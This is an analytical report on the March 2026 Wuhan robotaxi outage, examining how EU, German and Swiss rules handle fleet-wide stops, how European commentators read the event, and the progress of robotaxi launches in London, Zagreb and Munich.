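German law defines the minimal risk condition partly by where the vehicle stops. Under the wording that the Bundestag's transport committee proposed and parliament adopted, a vehicle reaches this condition by stopping in a place that is as safe as possible and switching on its hazard lights. The aim is the greatest possible safety for passengers, other road users and third parties, with due regard to the traffic. A car that stops in the fast lane when it could have reached the shoulder has therefore not reached a minimal risk condition. The hazard lights that flashed in Wuhan would have met only part of the definition. "As safe as possible" leaves room for the same dispute about what the car could have done, but a German operator could not claim that any stable stop was enough.

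The Swiss ordinance does not specify where a car should stop. But it requires EU type approval, so the EU standard of the safest possible place normally applies in Switzerland too.

### Who has to respond, and how quickly

Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer can design a car that needs no remote operator. If the safety concept includes one, passengers must be able to call the operator through an audiovisual link, and the operator must be able to see inside and around the car by camera and open powered doors. The operator provides remote assistance and may confirm or request manoeuvres but may not drive, so the remote drivers whom Smith found in Baidu's Wuhan support centre would not fit this role.

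The regulation sets no deadline for answering a passenger's call and no minimum number of staff. A car can have all the equipment the regulation requires even if its passenger calls for half an hour without reaching anyone. The regulation does require a way out of a stationary vehicle in an emergency.

In Germany, section 1f requires the technical supervisor to contact the passengers immediately once a car has entered the minimal risk condition, and to take the measures needed to keep the traffic around it safe. The German word for "immediately", *unverzüglich*, means "without culpable delay", so the duty depends on how the supervisor acts and has no fixed deadline. If a hundred cars stop and three supervisors work through the calls as fast as they can, the supervisors may not be at fault. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs the service, could still be, because it must make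 sure that someone performs the supervisor's duties.

German operators must also remove a car in the minimal risk condition from the road without delay. In February 2026 the digital industry's association asked for a more practical reading of this duty, in line with the rules for conventional vehicles (Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026)). The request is reasonable for one broken-down car, since an ordinary driver also has to wait for a tow truck. It is less convincing for a fleet, because a hundred stopped robotaxis may depend on one recovery crew, with no drivers on board to try restarting them or help push them aside.

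Switzerland sets the most detailed duties. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator must contact the passengers and start the measures needed to keep traffic safe. The operator must also answer messages from passengers and third parties, call the police after an accident, and be reachable by the police through the vehicle or another channel. The Swiss Federal Council requires operators to do all this *zeitgerecht*, "in good time", but again sets no specific time limit. Operators must also work in Switzerland, which would rule out the foreign support centres that Waymo uses for its American cars.

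If a stopped car obstructs traffic, its keeper must promptly take steps to have it towed away, unless it can leave the road another way. Only the steps have to be prompt, so a keeper who calls a towing company at once has arguably complied, even if the truck takes two hours.

Many of these duties depend on the connection that has failed. A supervisor who has lost the link to a car cannot use it to speak to the passengers, look through the cameras or open the doors. The Swiss rules come closest to dealing with this. Applicants must show that operators and passengers can communicate at all times, which, taken literally, calls for a backup. They must also confirm that the radio link is reliable and its delay short enough throughout the operating area. But good radio coverage does not help if the fault is in the operator's servers, as it probably was in Wuhan.

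### One car or the whole operation

A type approval covers a vehicle design. The authority reads the manufacturer's documents, audits its safety management and tests vehicles on a track and on the road. The model form for the results has a heading for tests "under single failure". A backend outage is a single failure, and a tester can imitate it by cutting one car's connection. If the car then pulls over properly, it passes. The test cannot show what happens when a hundred cars try to stop on the same hard shoulder.

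The EU regulation requires tests to confirm that the automated driving system avoids disrupting traffic, for example by "blocking the lane because of too many MRMs" (minimal risk manoeuvres). This phrase is part of the general rules for testing a vehicle, so it more naturally describes one car that stops too often, although an authority could try to apply it to a fleet-wide stop. Applied to one car at a time, it would not catch a fleet whose cars each stop only once a year but all on the same evening.

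The safety target also does not count an evening when a hundred cars block the roads but nobody dies. The European Commission suggests an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would meet that target with one death every two years and nine months.

The annual limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type also does little to contain a shared fault. One year's quota is enough for a fleet the size of Apollo Go's in Wuhan, more vehicles can be added each year, and several types can depend on the same backend.

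Manufacturers already had to make safety arrangements with their suppliers. In March 2026, the European Commission amended the rules to extend this requirement to every organisation involved in deploying the system, including service providers. However, the new text exempts vehicle-related aspects such as operation from part of the requirement, so it does not make type approval an inspection of the control centre.

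The German rule on lost links is sensible for a single car, but if the supervisors' control centre goes offline, every car connected to it loses its link, and the law requires all of them to stop. They should stop in better places than the cars in Wuhan did. Sections 1d to 1l do not require the stops to be staggered or the control centre to have a backup, and they set no maximum number of cars per supervisor. An authority that approves an operating area could ask about these things, but the act does not require it to.

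Swiss cantons have the broadest mandate to review the whole operation. They may approve an operating area only if the service will not obstruct or overload traffic and has enough qualified operators with suitable workplaces. The applicant must submit a plan for how the operators will work. The ordinance does not specify whether "enough" means enough for an ordinary evening or for the worst one. If every car called at once, operators might not respond to the last passengers in good time.

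The federal roads office, ASTRA, gives cantons some non-binding guidance in its *Weisungen über die Genehmigung von Einsatzbereichen für führerlose Fahrzeuge* (2025). If an applicant's evidence is incomplete, a canton can assign fewer cars to each operator than the application proposed, or require regular reports. The canton decides from documents. It does not test the vehicles, and it generally cannot require trial drives before approval. It would therefore consider a fleet-wide stop only on paper, and only if it thought to ask about one.

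The Swiss texts also differ on what a company must do to expand its fleet. Under the ordinance, a company that wants more cars of the same type only has to submit their chassis numbers. ASTRA accepts this for a few extra cars but expects a new application when a fleet multiplies in size. ASTRA's view makes more sense for shared faults, because a server failure that stops a hundred cars can disrupt a city more than one that stops ten. But the ordinance is binding, and an operator could invoke it.

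### What an authority would learn afterwards

After a similar outage in Europe, an authority would have better data than outsiders have on Wuhan. EU rules require the car to record when it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre and when it comes to rest, with the position, the reason and a time accurate to one second. It must also record its requests to the remote operator. In Germany, the keeper has to store connection data such as transmission delay and available bandwidth. Investigators could use these records to count the stopped cars and see how long their requests went unanswered, if they had legal access to the data.

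They might have to ask for it. A manufacturer must report a collision without delay if someone needs medical help or the damage exceeds a threshold. It has a month to report a car that failed to reach a minimal risk condition when it should have. Communication problems go into the annual report, as averages per hour or kilometre. In the fleet of 1,000 cars above, a hundred stops on one evening would add one event per 36,500 hours of driving to that average.

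In Switzerland, the canton must suspend its approval if repeated, unusual manoeuvres seriously obstruct traffic, or if such obstruction is foreseeable. If a hundred cars made the same manoeuvre during one outage, the canton could argue that this was repetition, and that without a repair the cars would foreseeably do it again. The company might object that one outage is not a repetition. The approval stays suspended until the company proves that the problem is gone, which would be hard to do without disclosing the cause.

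## How commentators in Europe read the outage, from April 2026

Within a day of the Wuhan outage, Jack Stilgoe, a University College London professor who works on science and technology policy, told BBC News that driverless technology may be safer on average than human drivers but could "still go wrong in completely new ways". To make good choices about it, he added, "we need to understand entirely new types of risk". The Next Web, a technology news site founded in Amsterdam, quoted him on 1 April 2026. *Baidu robotaxi malfunction causes disruption on the streets of Wuhan*, an article on the trade site Movemnt, repeated his words and compared the outage with Waymo's stoppage in San Francisco.

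Stilgoe is the only independent expert in Europe known to have commented on the Wuhan outage in the press. Most other European coverage relayed news agency reports or gave a journalist's own conclusions. *System failure at Baidu stops robotaxis on the street in Wuhan*, on the German technology site heise, relayed what Reuters and the police had reported. *Panne stoppt selbstfahrende Taxis in China*, on stol.it, a German-language portal in the Italian province of South Tyrol, added passengers' social media posts but put Apollo Go's Wuhan fleet at 500 cars, about half the usual figure.

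French journalists returned to the subject in July, when China began issuing permits again. Tessier mentioned the outage as the reason for the permit freeze. San Vicente's article was promoted with the question of whether readers would trust these taxis after a hundred vehicles "hors de contrôle" ("out of control") had caused chaos in Wuhan. That phrase describes the cars poorly, since the problem was that they stood still. No Swiss expert is known to have commented, although Apollo Go was preparing a service in Switzerland. Radio interviews or paywalled columns could easily have been missed, but the European debate looks thin, and some of its arguments appear more fully in American and Chinese articles.

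### A new kind of risk

The Next Web took Stilgoe's point further, arguing that a fleet-wide failure creates dozens or hundreds of hazards at once, while a driver who falls ill at the wheel creates one. It concluded that existing rules, written for driver error and defects in single vehicles, were not designed for such failures. Stilgoe's quoted remarks do not mention regulation.

There is good evidence for a distinct kind of risk. About a hundred cars stopped in one city on one evening, which unrelated faults would almost never cause. This holds whether a server, a network or a software update failed, so the missing investigation report does not weaken the argument much.

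"Completely new" is a little too strong, since Waymo's cars had blocked streets in San Francisco three months earlier. But that disruption began with a power cut, and nothing comparable is known to have happened in Wuhan that evening. If the fault was Baidu's, as seems likely, a failure within one company can cause such an event without an outside trigger.

Writers on Chinese business reached similar views. Hu Minghe, in The Bamboo Works' *Robotaxis are autonomous taxis*, described a shift "from vehicle safety to system safety" and thought that China's pause could help the industry in the long run by building public trust. Wang thought that a system-wide failure may be harder to cope with than an isolated accident for operators still trying to earn a steady return. Later events support this view. After a single crash, a company may be able to withdraw one car, but Apollo Go lost about four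 months of business in its largest Chinese market.

The Next Web's claim about regulation is mostly right, though the article did not examine any particular law. European legislators had considered lost connections and staffing separately, but not together in an outage affecting a hundred cars.

The OECD's database of AI incidents also treats the outage as more than a set of vehicle faults. *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* classes it as harm to critical infrastructure, because the stopped cars disrupted city traffic. The entry's text is again AI-generated, so it carries little weight as expert opinion. The category is still sensible, because a database that counted only casualties would hardly register an incident without reported injuries.

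### Dependence on one control centre

*The day the robotaxis froze* (2026), from the American newsletter Tech Brew, argued most directly, based on Wuhan and San Francisco, that "centralized cloud systems make robotaxis especially vulnerable to shutdowns". It also concluded that there was no clear plan for when a whole fleet shuts down. The Next Web likewise blamed fleets that share backend systems. Neither outlet attributed the conclusion to an engineer.

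This argument, unlike the one about a new kind of risk, depends on what caused the outage. A lost link to the backend is the most plausible explanation but remains unconfirmed. If a bad software update stopped the cars, a second control centre would not have helped, and a backup server running the same faulty software would probably have failed too. A failure of the entire backend would not easily explain why only a small share of the fleet stopped, unless most of the cars were parked.

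Even if the cloud did fail, the argument treats two weaknesses as one, although they need different remedies. The first is that the backend can fail, which spare servers and a second network connection make less likely. The second is that the cars stood in traffic once it had failed. Tech Brew also pointed out that nobody could explain why they did. The second weakness is more important to fix, because a car that can leave the lane unaided copes with a broken server, a cut cable or a dead mobile network. The July column in ifeng reached much the same conclusion, that Baidu would have to prove its cars can handle a lost connection safely before it could regain the city's trust.

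One passenger's account suggests that at least one car detected a fault before it stopped. A woman named Zhou told the Chinese outlet behind City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* that she got in at around 20:30. The car kept announcing a problem, and after more than ten minutes it suddenly stopped on an elevated road. That may have been a quarter of an hour before police received their first calls, which Caixin puts at 20:57. If the announcements began while the car was still moving, which her account leaves unclear, the software had detected a fault and kept driving for several minutes, when it might have been able to leave the elevated road. This is one person's memory of a frightening evening, but Baidu could check it against the car's records.

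The Next Web also compared Waymo with Baidu but got the two companies the wrong way round. It wrote that Waymo has safety drivers available remotely while Baidu's fleet in Wuhan was fully driverless, and called this the difference between "inconvenience and entrapment". At least in early 2025, Baidu was the one whose remote staff could drive the cars. Remote staff are also of limited use in an outage. In San Francisco they could not keep up with the requests, and in Wuhan, if the link was down, a remote driver could not have seen the road.

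### Cyberattacks and foreign suppliers

No evidence has emerged that anyone attacked Baidu's systems, and no European expert is known to have suggested it. But if a single fault can stop a hundred cars, an intruder who gained control of the backend could presumably do the same and choose when. The outage gives a fair idea of the consequences of such an attack, but not of how hard it would be to break in.

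A rule like Germany's, which makes cars stop when they lose their link or an intruder gains access to it, could let an attacker halt part of a fleet by jamming the signal or attempting a break-in that the cars detect. That risk is reasonable to accept in order to keep intruders from controlling the cars, provided that the cars stop out of the way.

Concern about Chinese suppliers began before the outage. Topham (2025), *Spy in the cab?*, published in the Guardian on 23 December 2025, covered the fears raised by Uber and Lyft's plans to use Baidu's technology in London. Its headline was about espionage rather than breakdowns. After the outage, the British radio station Gaydio carried a Sky News report, *System malfunction causes more than 100 driverless taxis to stop mid traffic*, which noted that Baidu was due to bring its taxis to the UK that year. The Next Web expected that the pictures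 from Wuhan would not speed up talks with British regulators. Baidu's road tests in London still began in late July, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026).

Other European markets besides Britain were involved. Three Chinese robotaxi companies, Pony.ai, WeRide and Apollo Go, had been active in Europe since 2025, according to IMO (2026), a report by mobility researchers at the University of St. Gallen and the driving technology company Mobileye.

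A breakdown is not evidence of spying, and two incidents are far too few to show that Chinese systems fail more often than others. The cars that blocked streets in San Francisco belonged to Waymo, an American company. Baidu has not made the cause of the Wuhan outage public, so a European city that admits its cars depends on what the company tells regulators in private. This is a better reason to worry about the supplier, and it has little to do with nationality. Waymo disclosed more about San Francisco, though not everything. An authority should care most about whether it can obtain the records and question the engineers after a failure, which may be harder when the servers and staff are outside Europe.

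### Stranded passengers

The complaints about customer service are the most concrete part of the coverage. stol.it quoted a user who had filmed his unanswered calls and asked, "Apollo Go, are you paralysed?" He said he had been stuck in the middle of traffic for more than half an hour. Zhou told City News Service that she had called the emergency contact in the car and the app's customer service for a long time before anyone answered. They promised to send a specialist, but nobody had come an hour and a half later, and passing traffic police eventually rescued her. She said Apollo Go still charged her the full fare and customer service did not mention compensation. Her car had also advised her not to open the door, so the word "trapped", which many headlines used, fits her case fairly well even if the door was not locked.

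Other passengers received refunds, free rides or vouchers. The differences suggest the agents had no common instructions for an event this size, although Baidu may have corrected some of the charges later.

These accounts come from people who were there, and several describe the same long waits. They are relevant whatever the cause of the outage, because a company has to answer its passengers whether a server or a software update has failed. But they are not a fair sample, because someone who waits two hours on an elevated road is much more likely to talk to a journalist than someone who gets out at the next corner. Nobody has published how many of the stopped cars had passengers or how long the typical wait was.

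The outages in both cities also created work for public services that crash statistics do not include. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency management department, complained at a hearing on 2 March that police and rescue crews were having to move Waymo's cars themselves. She said they were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" and called this untenable. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) cites her remarks alongside the events in Wuhan.

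### Whether a good average is an answer

Robotaxi companies usually answer safety worries with averages. In November 2026 Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC …* (2026). Tony Han, the head of Baidu's competitor WeRide, was more cautious at a business forum in Riyadh. He said automated cars would probably never be 100% safe but would be ten times safer than people within a decade, which is roughly the level Li claimed for Baidu's cars in 2026. Gioino quotes Han's remarks without presenting them as a reply to Wuhan.

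Li's figure comes from Baidu itself. The best independent figures concern Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared more than 50 million miles (80 million km) of Waymo's driving with that of human drivers. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, the Ukrainian motoring site Auto24 reported in July 2026, which makes them about three and five times as safe by those measures. The researchers warned that the present system for reporting robotaxi crashes is too weak to monitor the technology on a large scale. Their results also cannot be applied to Baidu, which uses different cars and software in different cities.

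Even if Li is right, an average crash rate captures little of events like the Wuhan outage, partly because of what it counts. Police reported no injuries, so the outage adds nothing to a rate of injury crashes. The rear-end collisions would barely change a rate of all crashes. By mid-2026 Apollo Go had driven more than 240 million km with no staff on board, according to Baidu's figures in FintecDaily. A hypothetical five collisions that evening would add one crash per 48 million km. Neither rate would include the blocked ring roads or the hours passengers spent waiting.

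The other difficulty is that a fleet collects kilometres quickly and years slowly.

**Illustration 3. Three years without a mass outage (invented numbers).** A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 200 km a day, covers about 219 million km in three years, which is plenty for estimating how often its cars crash. The fleet has had no mass outage in that time. If mass outages happened at random at a true rate of one a year, the chance of three years without one would be e⁻³, or about 5%. Three clean years are therefore only just enough to make that rate look unlikely, and they are quite compatible with one outage every two years, for which the chance is 22%. Doubling the number of cars would improve the estimate of the crash rate but not of the mass outage rate, because the additional cars depend on the same backend.

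Averages can still show whether robotaxis reduce the total number of people hurt. If human drivers covering the fleet's distance would cause 100 injury crashes a year, a reduction of 81% leaves 19. A yearly mass outage would have to cause more than 81 additional injury crashes to outweigh that benefit, and police reported none from the Wuhan outage. This is a strong argument against banning robotaxis because of Wuhan. The argument is weaker when applied to failures that nobody has yet seen, such as a faulty update that makes hundreds of cars misjudge a distance at speed, because there is no record from which to estimate how often they would happen or how much harm they would do.

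Stilgoe and The Next Web both accepted that robotaxis may be safer on average, but asked whether people understand and can manage the rare large failures. Quoting a better average therefore does not rebut them. A company with an excellent crash rate can still owe the public a car that pulls over and a telephone line that somebody answers, and it can provide both without giving up that crash rate.

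### The Polish debate

No known Polish article analyses the Wuhan outage, and neither the Motor Transport Institute (ITS), whose director issues Poland's test permits, nor any Polish university expert is known to have commented on it. Some Polish outlets presumably carried the agency reports in April, but the identified Polish articles on robotaxis are about other worries.

On 22 August 2026, the daily Rzeczpospolita published a long article titled *Robotaksówki ruszają na podbój Europy* ("Robotaxis set out to conquer Europe"). Another version of the headline warned of sabotage, referring to London taxi drivers who had told the Financial Times about possible tricks such as cutting in front of the cars, boxing them in at junctions or smearing dirt on their sensors. The author, Paweł Rożyński, stressed the Chinese companies' enormous experience at home and the millions of rides that Apollo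 Go had completed. That passage doesn't mention Wuhan, where Apollo Go had stranded passengers less than five months earlier. The company had already completed most of those rides when its cars stopped, so they are weak evidence that it can prevent a mass outage.

Other Polish contributions compare a single computer with a single driver. In Polskie Radio's *Pojazdy autonomiczne* ("Autonomous vehicles"), Jakub Faryś, president of the Polish Automotive Industry Association, discussed whether the technology could eliminate human error, fatigue and recklessness, and how Polish law treats it. eGospodarka.pl's *Auta autonomiczne w Polsce* ("Autonomous cars in Poland") discusses whether an algorithm is safer than a driver and who is liable for its mistakes. It reports that 65% of Poles are afraid to hand control to a machine, a figure that reflects trust in automated cars generally, not reactions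 to the Wuhan outage.

More critical articles also focused on subjects other than the outage. Interia's *Autonomiczne taksówki nie takie bezpieczne* ("Autonomous taxis not so safe") covered American workplace records in which Waymo and Zoox had reported more than 20 injuries to employees testing robotaxis that braked sharply. *Autonomiczny system w Tesli jest świetny, tylko dlaczego przekracza prędkość* ("The autonomous system in Tesla is great, but why does it speed"), in the car magazine Auto Świat, relayed questions from the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, about why Tesla's driver assistance system breaks speed limits. A person must supervise that system at all times. These concerns are reasonable, but each could arise with a single car on the road.

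Distance probably explains much of this. Poland had no paid robotaxi service for such an outage to stop, and people there were still debating whether to allow robotaxis. Even in London, where tests were under way, attention seems to have shifted away from the outage by the summer. OECD's *Robotaxi Trials in London Raise Safety Concerns Amid AI Deployment* (2026), another AI-written entry, summarised the worries there in June as complex roads and vulnerable road users.

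## What became of the European launches, December 2025 to December 2026

In early December 2026, the public could ride in robotaxis in London, Zagreb and the north of Munich. Every car carried a safety driver, a person who could take over the driving. Companies call this person a specialist, a safety operator or a safety officer. Passengers paid in London and Zagreb and rode free in Munich.

The plans were more ambitious before the Wuhan outage of 31 March, above all in London, where the British government and Waymo had both promised driverless rides in 2026. London is clearly behind schedule, but it is much harder to show that the outage contributed to the delay.

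| City | Operator | Supplier of the driving system | Cars | Person on board? | Can the public ride? | Do passengers pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Uber | Wayve | 12 at launch, at most 15 | Yes, a licensed driver | Yes | Yes, the usual fare |
| London | Waymo | Waymo | No figure known | Yes | No | No passengers yet |
| London | Freenow (owned by Lyft) and, separately, Uber | Baidu | No public figure | Yes, in Freenow's tests | No, planned for 2027 | No passengers yet |
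| Zagreb | Verne, also through Uber's app | Pony.ai | No figure known | Yes, a licensed operator | Yes | Yes |
| Munich | Uber | Momenta | No figure known | Yes | Yes, in northern districts | No |

### The promises for London

In June 2025 the British government announced that people would be able to book driverless taxis through an app from spring 2026 (Fortune, 2025). The rides were to be a trial ahead of a wider rollout from the second half of 2027, when the government expected the Automated Vehicles Act to be fully in force. Uber planned to take part with Wayve, a British driving-software company.

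Waymo (2025) followed in October with plans for a London service in 2026. The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, welcomed the plans but noted that the service would run under the government's "proposed piloting scheme". The 2026 launch therefore depended on a permit that did not yet exist.

In January 2026 Waymo was more precise, but journalists reported different dates. Reuters' *US robotaxi group Waymo aims to launch in London by fourth quarter* (2026) gave the fourth quarter for a fully driverless service, while Fortune (2026) gave the third. Both may describe the same target, since a service that opens by the end of September is running by the fourth quarter. Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*, also reported that Waymo's timetable had commercial service starting in September.

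Baidu came last. In December 2025 Lyft and Uber each announced that they would bring Baidu's Apollo Go cars to London. Lyft had bought Freenow, a European taxi app, that summer, and Uber already had an agreement with Baidu elsewhere. Topham wrote that the Chinese robotaxis were due on London's streets in 2026. Whether Baidu now counts as late depends on whether the companies meant tests or passenger service.

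### Wayve: a paid ride with a driver

Wayve's robotaxi was the first that Londoners could book. In early August Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial. Caroline Russell, who chairs the elected London Assembly's transport committee, called the approval "not entirely unexpected" in *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026).

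Uber began offering the rides on 3 September. According to Wayve (2026), a passenger who orders one of three ordinary types of Uber may be matched with an electric Ford Mustang Mach-E that runs Wayve's software. The passenger can switch to a normal car before the Mach-E arrives, pays nothing extra and can travel anywhere in London except to or from the airports.

Few people will get to ride in a Wayve car. *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) reports 12 cars at the launch, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. If each car makes as many trips as an average driver, about one trip in 3,750 will be in a Wayve car.

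Wayve calls this the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the British category for pre-booked taxis. A licensed driver must therefore sit at the wheel, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey. A separate permit scheme, in force since 15 May, allows trials without a driver, but by early September no company in London had completed even the scheme's first stage.

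Popa concludes that the driver is there for a legal reason, not a technical one. The licence does require a driver, but it would do so whether or not the cars could manage alone, so the requirement does not show that they can. Kersley, who spent two weeks interviewing people at TfL and in the industry, lists the limits of the technology among the causes of London's delay.

### Waymo: tests with specialists at the wheel

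Waymo (2026) announced on 14 April, two weeks after the Wuhan outage, that its cars had begun driving themselves in London with trained specialists behind the wheel. Staff had previously driven the cars manually for tens of thousands of miles, partly to gather data for a simulated London. The company still expected to open a fully driverless service that year. London Assembly (2026) wrote in the plan for its robotaxi inquiry that operators generally aimed to have commercial services by the end of 2026.

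Waymo opened driverless services in four new American cities in September but still had no British permit. FutureSearch's *When will Waymo first offer a paid commercial driverless ride* (2026), a forecast based mainly on press reports and official statements, describes three remaining steps. The Vehicle Certification Agency has to list the car, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) has to grant the permit, and TfL has to consent. On 21 October TfL reported that no company's vehicle was on the list and that nobody had asked for its consent. On 25 November Waymo still said on its British website that it was not yet offering commercial rides.

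FutureSearch thinks a paid driverless ride is unlikely before mid-2027 and most likely in early 2028. For the later date, it assumes that Waymo will first spend months carrying employees or non-paying passengers, as it has usually done in America. Waymo could move faster, but not fast enough to meet its 2026 target, because it would need all three approvals within four weeks and TfL alone may take six.

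### Baidu: tests in Brent

Freenow and Baidu began their road tests on 28 July in Brent, a north-west London borough with urban and suburban streets. They use the RT6, a car Baidu designed for robotaxi services, with safety drivers on board. At about the same time, Uber announced that Apollo Go cars were driving on London's roads, according to TechNode.

The suspension at home did not stop Baidu from starting abroad. Its cars were driving in London traffic six days before the first reports that customers in Wuhan could order one again, though the cars in Brent had safety drivers and carried no passengers.

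In July, Telecompaper's *Baidu, Lyft start testing autonomous ride-hailing platform in London* reported that Baidu and Lyft hoped to carry the public from 2027, subject to regulatory approval. By the autumn they were also aiming to remove the safety drivers in 2027. Tessier (2026), in *Baidu teste ses robotaxis à Londres avant 2027* ("Baidu tests its robotaxis in London before 2027"), describes the goal as a commercial launch without drivers. EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026) adds that there was no confirmed date, although the companies had shown an RT6 at a London demonstration on 22 October.

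Under the plan, Lyft will run the booking platform and daily operations, and Baidu will provide the cars and technical support. If the backend failed, Lyft would be answering passengers, but Baidu would be the company that knew what had gone wrong. In Wuhan, Baidu did both jobs and still left callers waiting for half an hour. Splitting the work could help because Lyft would have its own phone lines and staff, but only if Baidu quickly tells Lyft which cars have stopped and whether they can move.

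### Zagreb and Munich

Zagreb was ahead of London. Verne, a company founded by the Croatian entrepreneur Mate Rimac, began charging for rides there in April, within a month of the Wuhan outage. On 19 August Verne, Uber and the Chinese company Pony.ai made rides available through Uber's app, the first time the app had offered robotaxis in Europe. Rzeczpospolita points out that the cars are not yet fully autonomous, since a licensed operator monitors each one and can take control.

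For Munich, Uber chose a different partner from the one in its best-known plan. Interia's *Europa gotowa na taksówki bez kierowców. Wybrano pierwsze miasto* ("Europe ready for driverless taxis. First city chosen") reported in June that Uber would use software from the Israeli company Autobrains and a computing and sensor platform from Nvidia. Uber gave no fleet size or start date and still needed approvals. The article predicted that Munich would be the first European city with Uber robotaxis, but Zagreb had them first.

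The Uber service that opened in Munich on 18 November uses technology from Momenta, a Chinese company. It covers much of the north of the city, including the area around the Olympic Park, and the two companies want to expand it gradually. Its main limitation is that an operator sits in the car, as Moto.pl noted in its headline, *Robotaksówki ruszyły w Monachium. Uber zabiera pasażerów, ale w samochodzie siedzi operator*.

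Momenta has a permit from Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority to test Level 4 cars on city streets throughout the country, so it does not need to ask each city. Gasgoo's *Chinese Robotaxis Expand Overseas, Face Scrutiny from European Passengers* (2026) calls Momenta the first Chinese company to obtain one. The permit covers only testing, and German law requires a separate operating permit for regular service, so the article is too generous in presenting the test permit as a benchmark for safety in Europe. Passengers in Munich are taking part in a trial, which is presumably one reason they ride free.

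Waymo is also preparing for Munich. In late November it was still mapping the city and getting ready for tests, and it plans to open the service to the public by late 2027.

### Switzerland, Volkswagen and the larger fleets

Baidu's Swiss partner is PostBus, the bus company of Swiss Post. In October 2025, PostBus announced that it would use Baidu's cars for an on-demand service in eastern Switzerland, with regular operation to begin no later than the first quarter of 2027. That deadline has not yet passed. The project will be a better test of Baidu's standing in Europe than the London trials, because a canton has to be satisfied that a regular service has enough operators and will not obstruct traffic.

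Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA is preparing an automated version of the electric ID. Buzz van, with a driving system from Mobileye, for Hamburg, Oslo and other cities. In late November, Gasgoo described the German projects of Volkswagen, Waymo and Baidu as mostly still in testing or small pilots. Volkswagen was thus at roughly the same stage as Baidu, although it was in its home market and had not had a mass outage.

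Gasgoo attributes the slow progress in Germany to the requirements for vehicles, operating areas and technical supervision, and to EU data protection law, since the cars film pedestrians and number plates. The driving systems must also learn local conditions such as tram tracks and cycle lanes. Gasgoo is a Chinese trade publication and may be reluctant to mention Wuhan, but these obstacles all predate the outage and also apply to Volkswagen.

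The largest and vaguest plan comes from Uber and Pony.ai, which want to put more than 2,000 robotaxis on European roads. Pony.ai's plans outside China total more than 4,000 cars, including projects still under negotiation. Its competitor WeRide intends to open a public service in Denmark in the first half of 2027.

Current EU rules would slow the rollout of such a fleet. They limit registrations to 1,500 a year for each type of driverless vehicle, so 2,000 cars of one type would need quotas from two years. Europe is also still far from the scale at which Wuhan's problem arose. If a shared fault stopped one in ten of those 2,000 cars, the proportion that apparently stopped in Wuhan, 200 would be standing in traffic, though probably in several cities. At the same rate, one or two cars would stop in Wayve's London fleet, each with a driver inside.

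### Whether Wuhan delayed anything

The dates do not show Baidu slipping further behind its plans than companies without such an outage, as it should have if the Wuhan outage had delayed it. Dent (2026), in *Lyft and Baidu start testing robotaxis in London*, wrote in July that Baidu had started its tests as promised the year before. However, the promise reported in December 2025 covered the whole of 2026, so Baidu could have lost several months without missing it.

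For passenger rides, the comparison depends on what the companies meant in December 2025. Baidu is on schedule if they meant only tests, but has slipped to 2027 if they meant to carry the public in 2026. Waymo has also slipped to 2027, though it had committed to a particular quarter. The government had promised driverless rides in spring 2026. Wayve opened to the public about three months after that spring ended, with a driver in the car.

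Waymo is an imperfect comparison because its own cars had blocked streets in San Francisco in December 2025. Wayve is a better one because it has had no known mass outage. But Wayve also had not obtained a driverless permit by September, and it avoided a longer wait by accepting a licence that requires a driver. With so few companies, a delay of a month or two that affected only Baidu would be impossible to detect.

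European launches using other Chinese companies' technology went ahead after the Wuhan outage. Pony.ai's cars became available on Uber in Zagreb less than five months after it, and Momenta's in Munich less than eight months after it. Both companies compete with Baidu and can argue that the failure was not theirs.

The British permit timetable accounts for much of the delay. Applications opened on 22 May, according to FutureSearch, and TfL has six weeks to respond to a request for consent. If a company had applied on the first day and passed every other check at once, but TfL had taken the full six weeks, the company would have had its answer on 3 July, after the end of spring. The government could have kept its promise only if every authority had agreed almost immediately.

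The available evidence suggests that the Wuhan outage did not delay the opening of the scheme itself. On 29 April, four weeks after the outage, Stonham (2026) reported in *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London* that the government was fast-tracking permits so that services could start that year. TfL was reluctant and warned that no existing automated vehicle met its licensing standards for carrying paying passengers.

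The pictures from Wuhan may have made TfL's officials more cautious, but the warning applied to every manufacturer, and TfL is not known to have given the outage as a reason. Its later approval of Wayve's cars also suggests that its main objection was to removing the driver.

Reports on London's delay give other causes. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL had refused to produce the guidelines companies needed. *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis*, a Reuters report in The Citizen, also lists delays at TfL among the remaining barriers. Haberler's *Londra'da sürücüsüz taksiler için düzenleyici engeller gecikmeye yol açıyor* (2026) ("Regulatory obstacles delay driverless taxis in London") attributes the delay to unfinished DVSA permits and TfL's missing operating rules.

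The anonymous accounts deserve some suspicion, since a company that is not ready has good reason to blame the regulator. The government also made clear in mid-October that the authorities could decide on permits without TfL's guidance, which makes the missing guidance a weaker excuse. Kersley found a more complicated mix of infighting at TfL, technology that was not good enough yet, and a power struggle at City Hall involving the Green Party. Worries about mass outages could be part of the technology problem, but they would be about robotaxis in general as much as about Baidu.

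By November, FutureSearch was citing a different safety problem, California's restrictions on Waymo's freeway driving, as an obstacle in London. The restrictions affected the company with the best independent safety figures and were fresher in people's minds than the outage in China eight months earlier.

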